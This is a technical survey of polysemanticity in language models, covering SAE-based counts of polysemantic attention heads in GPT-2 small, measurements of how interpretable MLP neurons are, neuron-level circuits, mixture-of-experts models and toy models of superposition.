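The argument for a lower bound is strongest for the 14 candidates. Ten features are a tiny sample of what a head writes, and the top ten could all belong to one role while features of another role rank just below them. Features of a role that several heads share also rank lower, because each head gets a low attribution score for them.

Kissane and colleagues found a shared feature of this kind in a two-layer model. It was active in questions beginning with "Which", and three heads each accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in its activation. A role like this could easily be missing from the top ten features of all three heads.

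There is direct evidence that the method missed roles in GPT-2 small. Some of the heads that help complete the Mary-and-John sentences showed no sign of this role among their ten features. Head 7.9's features concerned phrases of reasoning and justification, but Wang and colleagues found that it is one of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Head 10.10 is a more awkward case because it was one of the monosemantic candidates. Its features concerned completing capital letters, but it is also listed as a backup name mover. Unless completing a capital letter and copying a name are the same operation, head 10.10 belongs with the polysemantic heads.

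The SAEs were incomplete. The team tested them by replacing the activations of one attention layer at a time with the SAE's reconstruction and running the model on the Mary-and-John task. With replacements in layers 1 to 6, the model's output favored the correct name about as strongly as before. Replacements in layers 0, 7 and 8 noticeably weakened this effect, while those in the last layers strengthened it but distorted the model's predictions as a whole.

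Kissane and colleagues suspect that the late-layer SAEs lack features for heads such as 10.7, which suppresses copying of words already in the text. They also suggest that late layers use many features for particular names, which occur too rarely for an SAE to learn. A head's top ten features cannot include any that the SAE fails to represent.

### Why the true share could be lower

The lower-bound argument holds only if features that look unrelated actually belong to different roles. The team acknowledges that it may have missed some monosemantic heads, either because the pattern was visible only at another level of abstraction or because an SAE had learned a misleading feature.

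Whether head 5.10 counts as polysemantic depends on how broadly its role is described. All ten of its features tracked the topic of the text and made words related to that topic more likely. Krzyzanowski labelled the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. But making words that fit the current topic more likely can reasonably be described as a single role. This description also predicts that the head should do the same for topics outside the sample.

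He did not apply his standard equally strictly to every head. He included head 9.0 among the monosemantic candidates, although its features covered what happens to time, where to direct one's focus and what people do with their eyes. The description that covers all of these, tracking specific concepts, is at least as broad as the one that would have made head 5.10 monosemantic. Nobody has reported how often a second person would classify the heads the same way.

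Labels based on what a head writes can also differ from labels based on where it attends. Krzyzanowski described head 3.6 in terms of government bodies and extremes, which sounds like two roles. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* classifies it as a head that attends to the previous token. A head that always attends to the previous token and passes on information about it will write about many subjects, because the previous token could be almost anything. Kissane and colleagues did not analyse the QK circuits of the heads in their survey, so a head with one consistent attention rule could appear polysemantic.

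#### Feature splitting

SAEs make this problem worse by dividing one behaviour among many features. Each SAE feature has a single direction, but an induction head writes a different output for each token it copies, so the SAE needs a separate feature for each token, or at least for each group of similar tokens.

In the two-layer model, the team found 586 features with an attribution score of at least 0.6 for one induction head. Of these, 450 passed the automatic test, compared with 3 of 500 features chosen because they had little to do with that head. The features that passed stood for rules such as "'board' comes next by induction". Counting each feature as a role would give this head hundreds of roles.

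Methods designed specifically for attention have the same tendency. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, with roughly 6,000 simpler units that each write along one direction. Their list of interpretable units has separate entries for induction on last names, on abbreviations, after "and" or "with", and in Italian. The explanation in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is that such methods split any behaviour that needs several output directions, even where it would be better to treat it as one.

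Splitting did not mislead Krzyzanowski about heads 6.9 and 8.1, because induction was already a well-known behaviour and ten prepositions are easy to recognise as prepositions. The risk is greater when a head's operation has no familiar name. If a head performed one operation on contracts, recipes and football scores, the SAE might assign a separate feature to each subject, and a reader would have to work out the operation from features that seem unrelated.

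#### Unclear features

Some SAE features had no clear interpretation. In the samples of 30 features per layer, the interpretable share ranged from 60 percent in layer 8 to 97 percent in layers 0, 2 and 4. Under the team's rule, a feature that fits no group counts against classifying a head as monosemantic.

Suppose every head in GPT-2 small had exactly one role and its ten features were a random sample from its layer. By a rough calculation from the measured rates, all ten features would be interpretable in only about 35 of the 144 heads. The strictest standard would then classify about three-quarters of the heads as polysemantic, even though none of them were.

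The same calculation gives about 90 heads with at most two uninterpretable features, but Krzyzanowski found only 22 heads with at most two exceptions. Unclear features alone therefore cannot explain the result, although they make it very hard for a head to meet the "all ten related" standard. Their real effect could be smaller or larger, since a head's top features are not a random sample and a reader may be able to group a feature without fully understanding it.

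#### Ranking by share

The ten features are the ones most specific to a head, which are not necessarily the ones it writes most often or the ones that most affect the model's predictions. Suppose nine-tenths of a head's output is for induction, but two other heads also write the induction features. If the head also wrote ten rare features that no other head used, those ten would top the ranking and induction would not appear. The head would still be polysemantic, but someone using the ranking to find out what it mostly does would get the wrong answer.

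Some heads did not match any feature well. Head 1.8 seemed to track context over long distances, but its attribution scores were very weak.

### What the figure means

Some of these errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so "at least 90 percent" is too strong. It would be a true lower bound only if none of the 130 heads were monosemantic, and head 5.10 plausibly is. A much safer claim is that most heads in GPT-2 small write features on several apparently unrelated subjects, which still holds under the looser classes in the table and the calculation about unclear features. It is less certain how many of those heads perform several distinct operations, as 10.2 does.

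The figure estimates how many heads are polysemantic, but it is also easy to misread as a failure rate. He et al. cite the same project for "failed interpretation attempts" on more than 90 percent of GPT-2's heads. But Krzyzanowski recorded groupings of features for heads throughout the network, including many that he classed as polysemantic. In his notes, he described head 7.5 as "highly polysemantic", though he could still see that some of its features tracked family relationships. A head with two well-understood roles counts towards the 90 percent even though a researcher could explain it completely.

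The figure also does not measure how often a head switches between roles. A head that did one thing on 99 percent of tokens and something else on the rest would count the same as a head that did each on half of them. Because the figure covers only the attention heads of one small model, it cannot be used as an estimate of the share of polysemantic neurons or of polysemantic heads in current models.

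### Later counts

No later count of this kind has turned up for GPT-2 small or a larger model. Recent studies give examples instead. Luger and colleagues describe a few heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, and Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, automatically labelled the strongest reading directions of all 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. One of those heads connects words like "pumpkin" to holidays such as Halloween and also responds to phrases about where someone comes from. Cho and colleagues did not calculate from these labels what share of heads are polysemantic, and they warn that automatic labelling can produce plausible explanations for random directions.

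The closest thing to a count comes from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They did not need to run the model on any text to classify its heads. For each head they multiplied the OV matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices, which gives a score for every pair of tokens $(s, t)$: how strongly the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. They then checked these scores against 20 relations in four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). For a relation $R$ with a list $D_R$ of example pairs, such as France and Paris for "country to capital", a head's score is the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most:

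$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(s)\right]$$

A head counts as implementing the relation if the score is at least 15 percent. Elhelo and Geva also counted heads that suppress the related token instead of promoting it. The classification has some causal support. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads for "country to capital" reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 97 percent to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 95 percent.

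Among the heads that implemented at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was:

| Model | Heads spanning several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

These shares are far below 90 percent, but they measure something much narrower. A head that maps countries both to their capitals and to their languages counts as having one category. The total excludes heads that implement none of the 20 relations, and the method cannot detect roles that depend on a token's position or on longer context. Elhelo and Geva also report that every head they compared with earlier studies had further functions. Those heads include the name movers of GPT-2 small, and one of these name movers, head 9.9, was among Krzyzanowski's monosemantic candidates.

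*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests that heads become more polysemantic as models grow, because larger models pack more functions into each head. By contrast, Elhelo and Geva describe the share in the table as generally falling with size. But the share doesn't differ between the two Pythia models or between the two Llama models, even though the larger Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters. It differs only between families, which also differ in architecture, training data and vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the low share in Llama-3.1 8B may be due to its attention design, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

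## How common polysemantic neurons are

There is no agreed percentage of neurons that are polysemantic, because each study has measured something different: how well a short description predicts a neuron's activity, how clear its examples look to a person, whether a similar neuron appears in a second training run, or how few neurons account for a behaviour. These measures are all relevant to polysemanticity, but none is a count of neurons with two or more unrelated meanings. Results from 2023 and 2024 suggested that readable neurons were rare. Later work has shown that how common they are depends on the strength of the activations, the layer and the type of model.

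### Early measurements

The largest early survey, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activations. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. According to OpenAI, more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. By a looser criterion, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the same project's explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

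The other 98 percent are not necessarily polysemantic, because the shortfall in scores was partly due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, and scores rose when it revised an explanation in light of possible counterexamples.

High scores were also unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8 and tested their explanations on new sentences. Only 64 percent of the sentences that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanation covered only 50 percent of the sentences that activated it. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

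The original score could miss such errors because it used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the explanation can get a perfect score. The score would miss a rare second meaning for the same reason. However, Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the unexplained triggers may have been very weak. They also tested for causal effects, for example by swapping a "years" neuron's activation between two prompts that ask for the following year, and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations.

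Bricken and colleagues instead used a human rater, who scored neurons and SAE features from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons without knowing which was which. The 14-point scale covered the rater's confidence, how well the examples and the effect on the next token fitted the interpretation, and how specific the interpretation was. The median SAE feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The gap is large, but a neuron with no visible pattern is different from a neuron with several clear ones, and a one-layer model is much simpler than the models people use.

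Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. A neuron that appears in separate training runs is more likely to reflect something in the text than an accident of one run. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, and most of these had a clear interpretation, such as a particular letter, a position in the text or a topic. That range is a low estimate of the share of readable neurons, because a neuron could have exactly one meaning and still have no close counterpart if the other four models spread that meaning over several neurons.

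The closest thing to a count of meanings per neuron comes from 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, cited in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. The neurons they examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Some of those patterns may have been related, so even this figure cannot be turned into a share of polysemantic neurons.

### Setting weak activations aside

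Unlike SAE features, neurons have no sparsity penalty. They are often slightly active, which puts them at a disadvantage in tests designed for SAEs. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) therefore tested neurons both unchanged and with all but the ten largest activations at each token set to zero. They ran both versions through a standard set of SAE benchmarks. One of these is a description score like that of Bills and colleagues, except that the language model predicts only whether the unit is active, not how strongly.

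One team member also rated 50 units of each kind by reading the ten texts that activated each unit most, again without knowing where the units came from. The results below are for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 9,216 neurons per layer.

| Units | Description score | Interpretable units out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.71 | 14 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations only | 0.77 | 18 |
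| SAE features | 0.78 | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 27 |
| Neurons with random, untrained weights | 0.68 | not rated |

Removing the weak activations closed most of the gap in description scores between neurons and SAE features, and did the same in Llama-3.1-8B. In the human ratings, the differences between the first three rows could be due to chance, given 50 units each. Only the transcoder clearly did better than the plain neurons, and most of its advantage came from features for surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

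These results narrow the gap between neurons and SAE features mainly by making the features look worse. The rater found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons, which agrees with the early studies that most neurons are hard to interpret, but also found none in 35 of the 50 SAE features. The description score is also a crude measure, since neurons with random weights, which cannot have learned any concept, scored only 0.03 below trained ones.

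The ten largest activations accounted for only 16 percent of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. So a neuron could look clean in this test and still contribute a lot of unexplained activity at other times.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion with the same general method. It reported that SAE features were much more interpretable than neurons, even after a similar restriction to the most active neurons. The disagreement may partly depend on which of a neuron's activations the examples are drawn from.

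### Coherent at the top, mixed lower down

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this directly on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They gave a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit, ten that activated another and one further excerpt, and asked which unit the last excerpt activated. In one version, the ten excerpts for each unit came from the top of its activation range. In the other, they sorted each unit's excerpts by activation strength, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each.

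Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest excerpts, but noticeably worse on excerpts from the wider range. A study that looks only at top examples will therefore find many more coherent neurons than one that samples widely, even in the same layer of the same model.

Neuron 5039 in that layer is an example of what the wider range can contain. Its 4,096 strongest activations in a sample of text fell into groups that included "red", "transparent" (together with "clear" and "clarity"), "display", "visibility", "appearing" and "redirect". Some of these groups are related, since several concern seeing and "redirect" begins with "red". But the activations also included transparency in the sense of open communication, and it is hard to find a description that covers both that and the colour red.

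A polysemantic neuron might pass the sorting test if its meanings are clear, because the test shows only that a unit's examples are recognisable. If a neuron's ten excerpts were half about cats and half about cars, a judge could still assign a new excerpt about cats to the right neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. Gemma 3's neurons are gated, and their strong activations are positive about as often as negative. When strongly active, a gated neuron responds roughly to the input direction $w_{\text{in}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if the activation is positive and to $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if it is negative. These two directions are nearly at right angles. A neuron whose two signs had unrelated meanings would be polysemantic in a count of whole neurons, but two coherent units in Shabalin and Piotrowski's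 count.

How much the weaker activations matter depends on whether later layers use them. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLP layers with versions that kept only the most active neurons. Without any correction, the model's predictions became much worse. After they trained a linear map to adjust the reduced output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output better. This suggests that strong activations carry most of what the model needs for its predictions, though the linear map may have compensated for some of the missing activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect from informal checks that some weaker activations are just as interpretable as the strong ones, but they did not study this systematically.

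### Small circuits made of polysemantic neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that relatively few neurons can explain a behaviour, which suggests that neurons are not poor units of explanation. They searched Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons, for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

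The measure $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb. For a circuit $C$, Arora and colleagues replaced the activations of all units outside it with their averages and compared the result with the full model $M$ and with a model in which they had replaced every unit, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

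A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the units inside the circuit and leaves the rest alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the task on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the network can't perform the task without it. About 200 neurons came close to both values, matching the circuits that Arora and colleagues built from SAE features.

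#### Where to measure

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, largely because they counted an MLP layer's outputs as neurons, rather than its activations. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 activations, then multiplies them by the down-projection matrix to get the 4,096 outputs that it adds to the residual stream.

Those outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary, and a single neuron usually contributes to nearly all of them. If a behaviour depended on a single neuron, one number would describe its contribution before the down-projection. Describing it afterwards would take thousands of numbers, each of which would also include contributions from the other 14,335 neurons. Arora and colleagues found that measuring before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

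The rest of the gap came from how neurons were chosen. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's importance by moving its activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on another and averaging the effect on the output. Neuron circuits chosen this way were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given sentence and needs only one backward pass. This closed the gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

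#### Why several meanings need not make a circuit large

A circuit describes what happens on one kind of input, but polysemanticity concerns what a neuron does across all inputs. A neuron might respond to plural subjects, Korean text and web addresses. In "The parents", only the first is present, so the agreement circuit shows only the neuron's response to plural subjects. The procedure also compares sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so activity that is the same in both cancels out.

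A circuit would be larger if the network spread each feature thinly over thousands of neurons. The agreement result is good evidence against that for this task, but each of the 200 neurons could still have several meanings.

Several ambiguous neurons can also jointly represent one meaning. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, three neurons in layer 22 are active when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Neuron 5039 mixes "red" and "transparent", neuron 7405 responds to colour words in general, and the third responds to similar-sounding pieces of words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". "Red" is the only thing all three have in common. One transcoder feature that was active only on "red" had an output direction close to a weighted sum of four neurons, with neurons 5039 and 7405 contributing the most. The cosine similarity was 0.85 for the sum and 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone.

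In a second, similar case, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. The group that promotes the answer, "Austin", includes a neuron for words ending in "un", and the group for Dallas includes one that responds mainly to Houston. These neurons make sense as parts of this circuit, but nobody would connect the "un" neuron with Texas after seeing it by itself.

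Other neurons were more specific. One neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" in phrases about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation up and down on 50 questions about state capitals, and in most cases they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence that the neuron has the role its description suggests, but it doesn't rule out other roles, since every question was about capitals.

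The same caution applies to another test in which neurons did well. For each of 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming code and toxicity, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single unit that best separated the two classes. In all eight models, the best neuron did at least as well as the best transcoder feature, on average across the tasks. A neuron can separate positive from negative reviews well even if it also activates on unrelated text.

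### Early and late layers

Transcoders offer a way to compare layers. A transcoder's features can use any directions to approximate an MLP layer, so if they reproduce single neurons, those neurons are probably useful units already. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for "neuron features", which are transcoder features whose reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

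Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, such features made up 8.9 percent of the transcoder's dictionary but 63.8 percent of its activations, because they activate far more often than the others. In the first few layers, their share of activations was close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

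The pattern holds across most of the 13 open transcoders examined, but less consistently than results from one model suggest. Averaged over the second half of each model's layers, neuron features made up more than half of the activations in seven transcoders and between 14 and 48 percent in the other six. In the first half, the averages ranged from 10 to 46 percent. The share was lower in the second half than in the first for two models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

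Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that neurons with a matching transcoder feature are easier to interpret. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the rater could interpret 23 of 50 neurons whose output vectors were nearly identical to a transcoder feature's, but only 9 of 50 with no similar counterpart.

But a match does not show that a neuron is monosemantic. One transcoder had a feature that copied neuron 5039, including its mixture of "red" and "transparent". Neuron features also tend to cover only part of what their neurons do. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, even counting the neuron as active only when it was among the top 32 at that token. This fits the sorting test. The neuron feature may copy only the neuron's strong activations, while other features cover the rest.

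The share also depends on how the transcoder was trained. For that same layer, the share of activations fell from 30 to 15 percent with one training method as the dictionary grew from 32,000 to a million features, but stayed near 47 percent with another. None of these numbers measures the percentage of monosemantic neurons in the layer.

Transcoder features may not be the right standard. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and in most settings, most of the features that appeared in both matched neurons. The others may be real features that the network spreads over several neurons, or they may be products of the training method. One type of transcoder learned about 67,000 features that recurred in a second run, and at most 13,000 of these matched neurons, which suggests that there is more to find than neuron features.

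The early GPT-2 XL results suggest the opposite about depth. OpenAI reported that explanations worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Both findings could be true if neurons near the end of the network have a clear role in choosing the next word but are hard to describe from the text that activates them. The difference may also come from the models, since GPT-2 has plain neurons rather than gated ones.

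### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Neurons do worst on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they searched the first six layers for the unit that best distinguished the phrase from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the excerpt that most strongly activated this unit contained the phrase.

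| Model | Units | Top excerpt contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | transcoder features | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

In the two dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, almost no phrase had its own neuron, but the neurons still held the information needed to identify the phrases. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron in a layer separated a phrase from its near misses with an average score of 0.85 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With eight neurons, the score rose to at least 0.98. The neurons respond to other things besides the phrases, but several together can identify a phrase that no single neuron can.

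A neuron could fail this test without being strictly polysemantic. The best neuron for "social security" might respond to "security" in any context, which is one broad meaning rather than several unrelated ones. The transcoder's advantage also depends on training. A second transcoder for Qwen 3 4B detected the phrases about as well, but its top excerpts contained them only 2.6 percent of the time.

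Each MLP layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, contains 128 small networks, or experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and one additional expert is shared by all tokens. The routed experts have 90,112 neurons per layer in total, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that more of these neurons can have narrow roles because there are so many of them and only a small part can be active at once. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, which is also larger and newer than the dense ones. The model's other neurons, apparently those of the shared expert, matched the phrase in only 0.9 percent of cases.

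Nearly all the evidence on neurons comes from dense models, but many of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts. A first look at how Gemma 4 uses its experts suggests that the shared expert plays a substantial part, because in most layers the routed experts together had less than half of the influence on the model's prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at a handful of examples in two other mixture-of-experts models and judged the shared expert's neurons to be largely polysemantic. They also suspect that even within a single routed expert, the model represents features as combinations of a few neurons.

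The effect of model size is harder to assess. In the Gemma 3 family, two-thirds of the way through the network, the share of transcoder activations that came from neuron features rose from 57.9 percent in the 1B model to 82.8 percent in the 27B model. But the transcoders all had the same number of features while the number of neurons per layer tripled, so a larger share of the features was bound to match some neuron. Architecture could also matter. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may have let models fit in more features while keeping their activations sparse. If they are right, the results are better for Llama and Gemma than for GPT-2 partly because the networks changed and partly because researchers now measure them differently.

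## The superposition argument for sharing neurons

If every neuron had exactly one meaning, a layer could represent no more features than it has neurons. The superposition argument is that when features are rare enough, a network does better by letting them share neurons and accepting occasional errors than by leaving some out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested this argument on networks small enough to inspect completely.

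### The premises

The argument assumes that there are more useful features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, mention that researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it likely that this was still orders of magnitude short of the full number. Such totals depend on the size of the learned dictionary, so they are weak evidence of how many features the network has. But a shortage of neurons is plausible without an exact count, given how many people, places, phrases and pieces of software a model could usefully tell apart.

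The shortage also depends on the architecture. In a standard MLP layer, a neuron that is rarely active takes as much computation as one that is often active. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of the computation for rarely active neurons, so Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition.

Most features also have to be rare. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music, and Elhage and colleagues guess that they are mentioned in far fewer than one token in a million. If two independent features are each active with probability $p$, both are active at once with probability $p^2$, which is one in a million when $p$ is one in a thousand.

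The next premise is that a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $m$. Features stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere, meaning that each slightly changes the readings of the others. The last premise is that a nonlinearity such as ReLU can remove much of this interference by setting small or negative readings to zero.

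If all of this holds, adding a feature to a full layer can lower the loss by more than the extra interference raises it. Elhage and colleagues tested this reasoning in toy models, but they built the many rare features into the data, so their results cannot show that real text has so many.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network with one neuron for each of $n$ features and asked whether a layer with only $m$ dimensions could store those neurons' activations and give them back. In their synthetic data, each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network and its loss are

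$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The network stores and reads feature $i$ along the same direction, column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$. To read the feature, it takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$, adds the constant $b_i$ and applies the ReLU. The feature's importance, $I_i$, is how heavily errors on it count.

Without the final ReLU, the network learned the $m$ most important features and ignored the rest, however rare they were. With the ReLU, it did the same when all features were always active, but it stored more features as they became rarer. In an example with five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when all features were always active. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each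 pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

The loss explains why the ReLU matters so much. For the linear network, it is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. Both arise even when only one feature is active, because an active feature $i$ disturbs the reading of every feature $j$ whose direction overlaps with its own. Making features rarer shrinks both losses together, so it does not favor sharing neurons in the linear network.

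With the ReLU, the loss on an input with one active feature of strength 1, summed over the choice of feature, becomes

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

Negative overlaps now add no error, since the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. A slightly negative $b_j$ also removes small positive overlaps. It lowers the true readings too, but the network can compensate with larger weights. Interference remains on inputs with several active features, and those inputs become a smaller part of the data as features become rarer.

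### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, used earlier to define superposition, a single number stores the difference between two features that are each 0 or 1, so their directions are +1 and −1. Shi and colleagues use this case to compare the loss from sharing with the loss from dropping a feature. The table shows how the network processes each possible input when $p = 0.05$.

| Features | Stored number | Reading after ReLU | Squared error | Probability |
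|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | neither | 0 | 0.9025 |
| first only | 1 | first only | 0 | 0.0475 |
| second only | −1 | second only | 0 | 0.0475 |
| both | 0 | neither | 2 | 0.0025 |

Sharing the neuron gives an expected error of $2p^2$, or 0.005. The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always read the second as absent, which is wrong whenever the second feature is present. Its expected error is $p$, or 0.05, ten times as large. Sharing has the lower error whenever $2p^2 < p$, that is, when $p$ is below one half.

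The threshold depends on what the network outputs for a dropped feature. If it output the feature's average value instead of zero, the loss from dropping the feature would be $p(1-p)$, and sharing in the same way would give a lower loss only when $p$ is below one third. This hardly matters for rare features, since at $p = 0.05$ the loss from dropping one falls only to 0.0475.

### Three features in a plane

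Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, like lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The dot product of any two directions is then −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the three readings before the ReLU are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the output matches the input exactly at any strength.

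Two active features of strength 1 give readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network recovers the right features, but at half strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the stored vector is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate such collisions with colours. The three directions stand for red, green and blue light. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three primaries can be present at once.

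For features that are 0 or 1, the expected error of the triangle is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$, which is 0.0039 at $p = 0.05$. The error would be 0.005 if one feature had its own dimension and the other two formed an opposite pair, and 0.05 if one of the three were dropped. Here, how the features share dimensions affects the error much less than whether they share at all.

### Own dimension, shared or dropped

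So far the features have been equally important. Suppose now that errors on the second of two features count $I$ times as much as errors on the first. With 0/1 features and one dimension, the costs are:

| What the dimension stores | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| first feature only | $Ip$ |
| second feature only | $p$ |
| both, in opposite directions | $(1+I)p^2$ |

Sharing gives the lowest loss when $I$ lies between $p/(1-p)$ and $(1-p)/p$. At $p = 0.3$ the range is narrow, from 0.43 to 2.3. At $p = 0.05$ it runs from 1/19 to 19, so the two features share the dimension even when one matters ten times as much as the other. Outside the range, storing only the more important feature gives the lowest loss.

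Elhage and colleagues mapped the same three outcomes by training small networks to represent two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first and the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01, and they trained ten networks at each combination. The result resembles a phase diagram in physics, with regions where the second feature is not represented, shares the dimension with the first, or has it to itself. The boundaries are sharp because the best solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to another.

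In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without the constant $b$ and found another arrangement. When both features are common and important, the network can store something close to their sum. The single dimension then responds to both features, but neither can be recovered well, so the features share a dimension without being in superposition.

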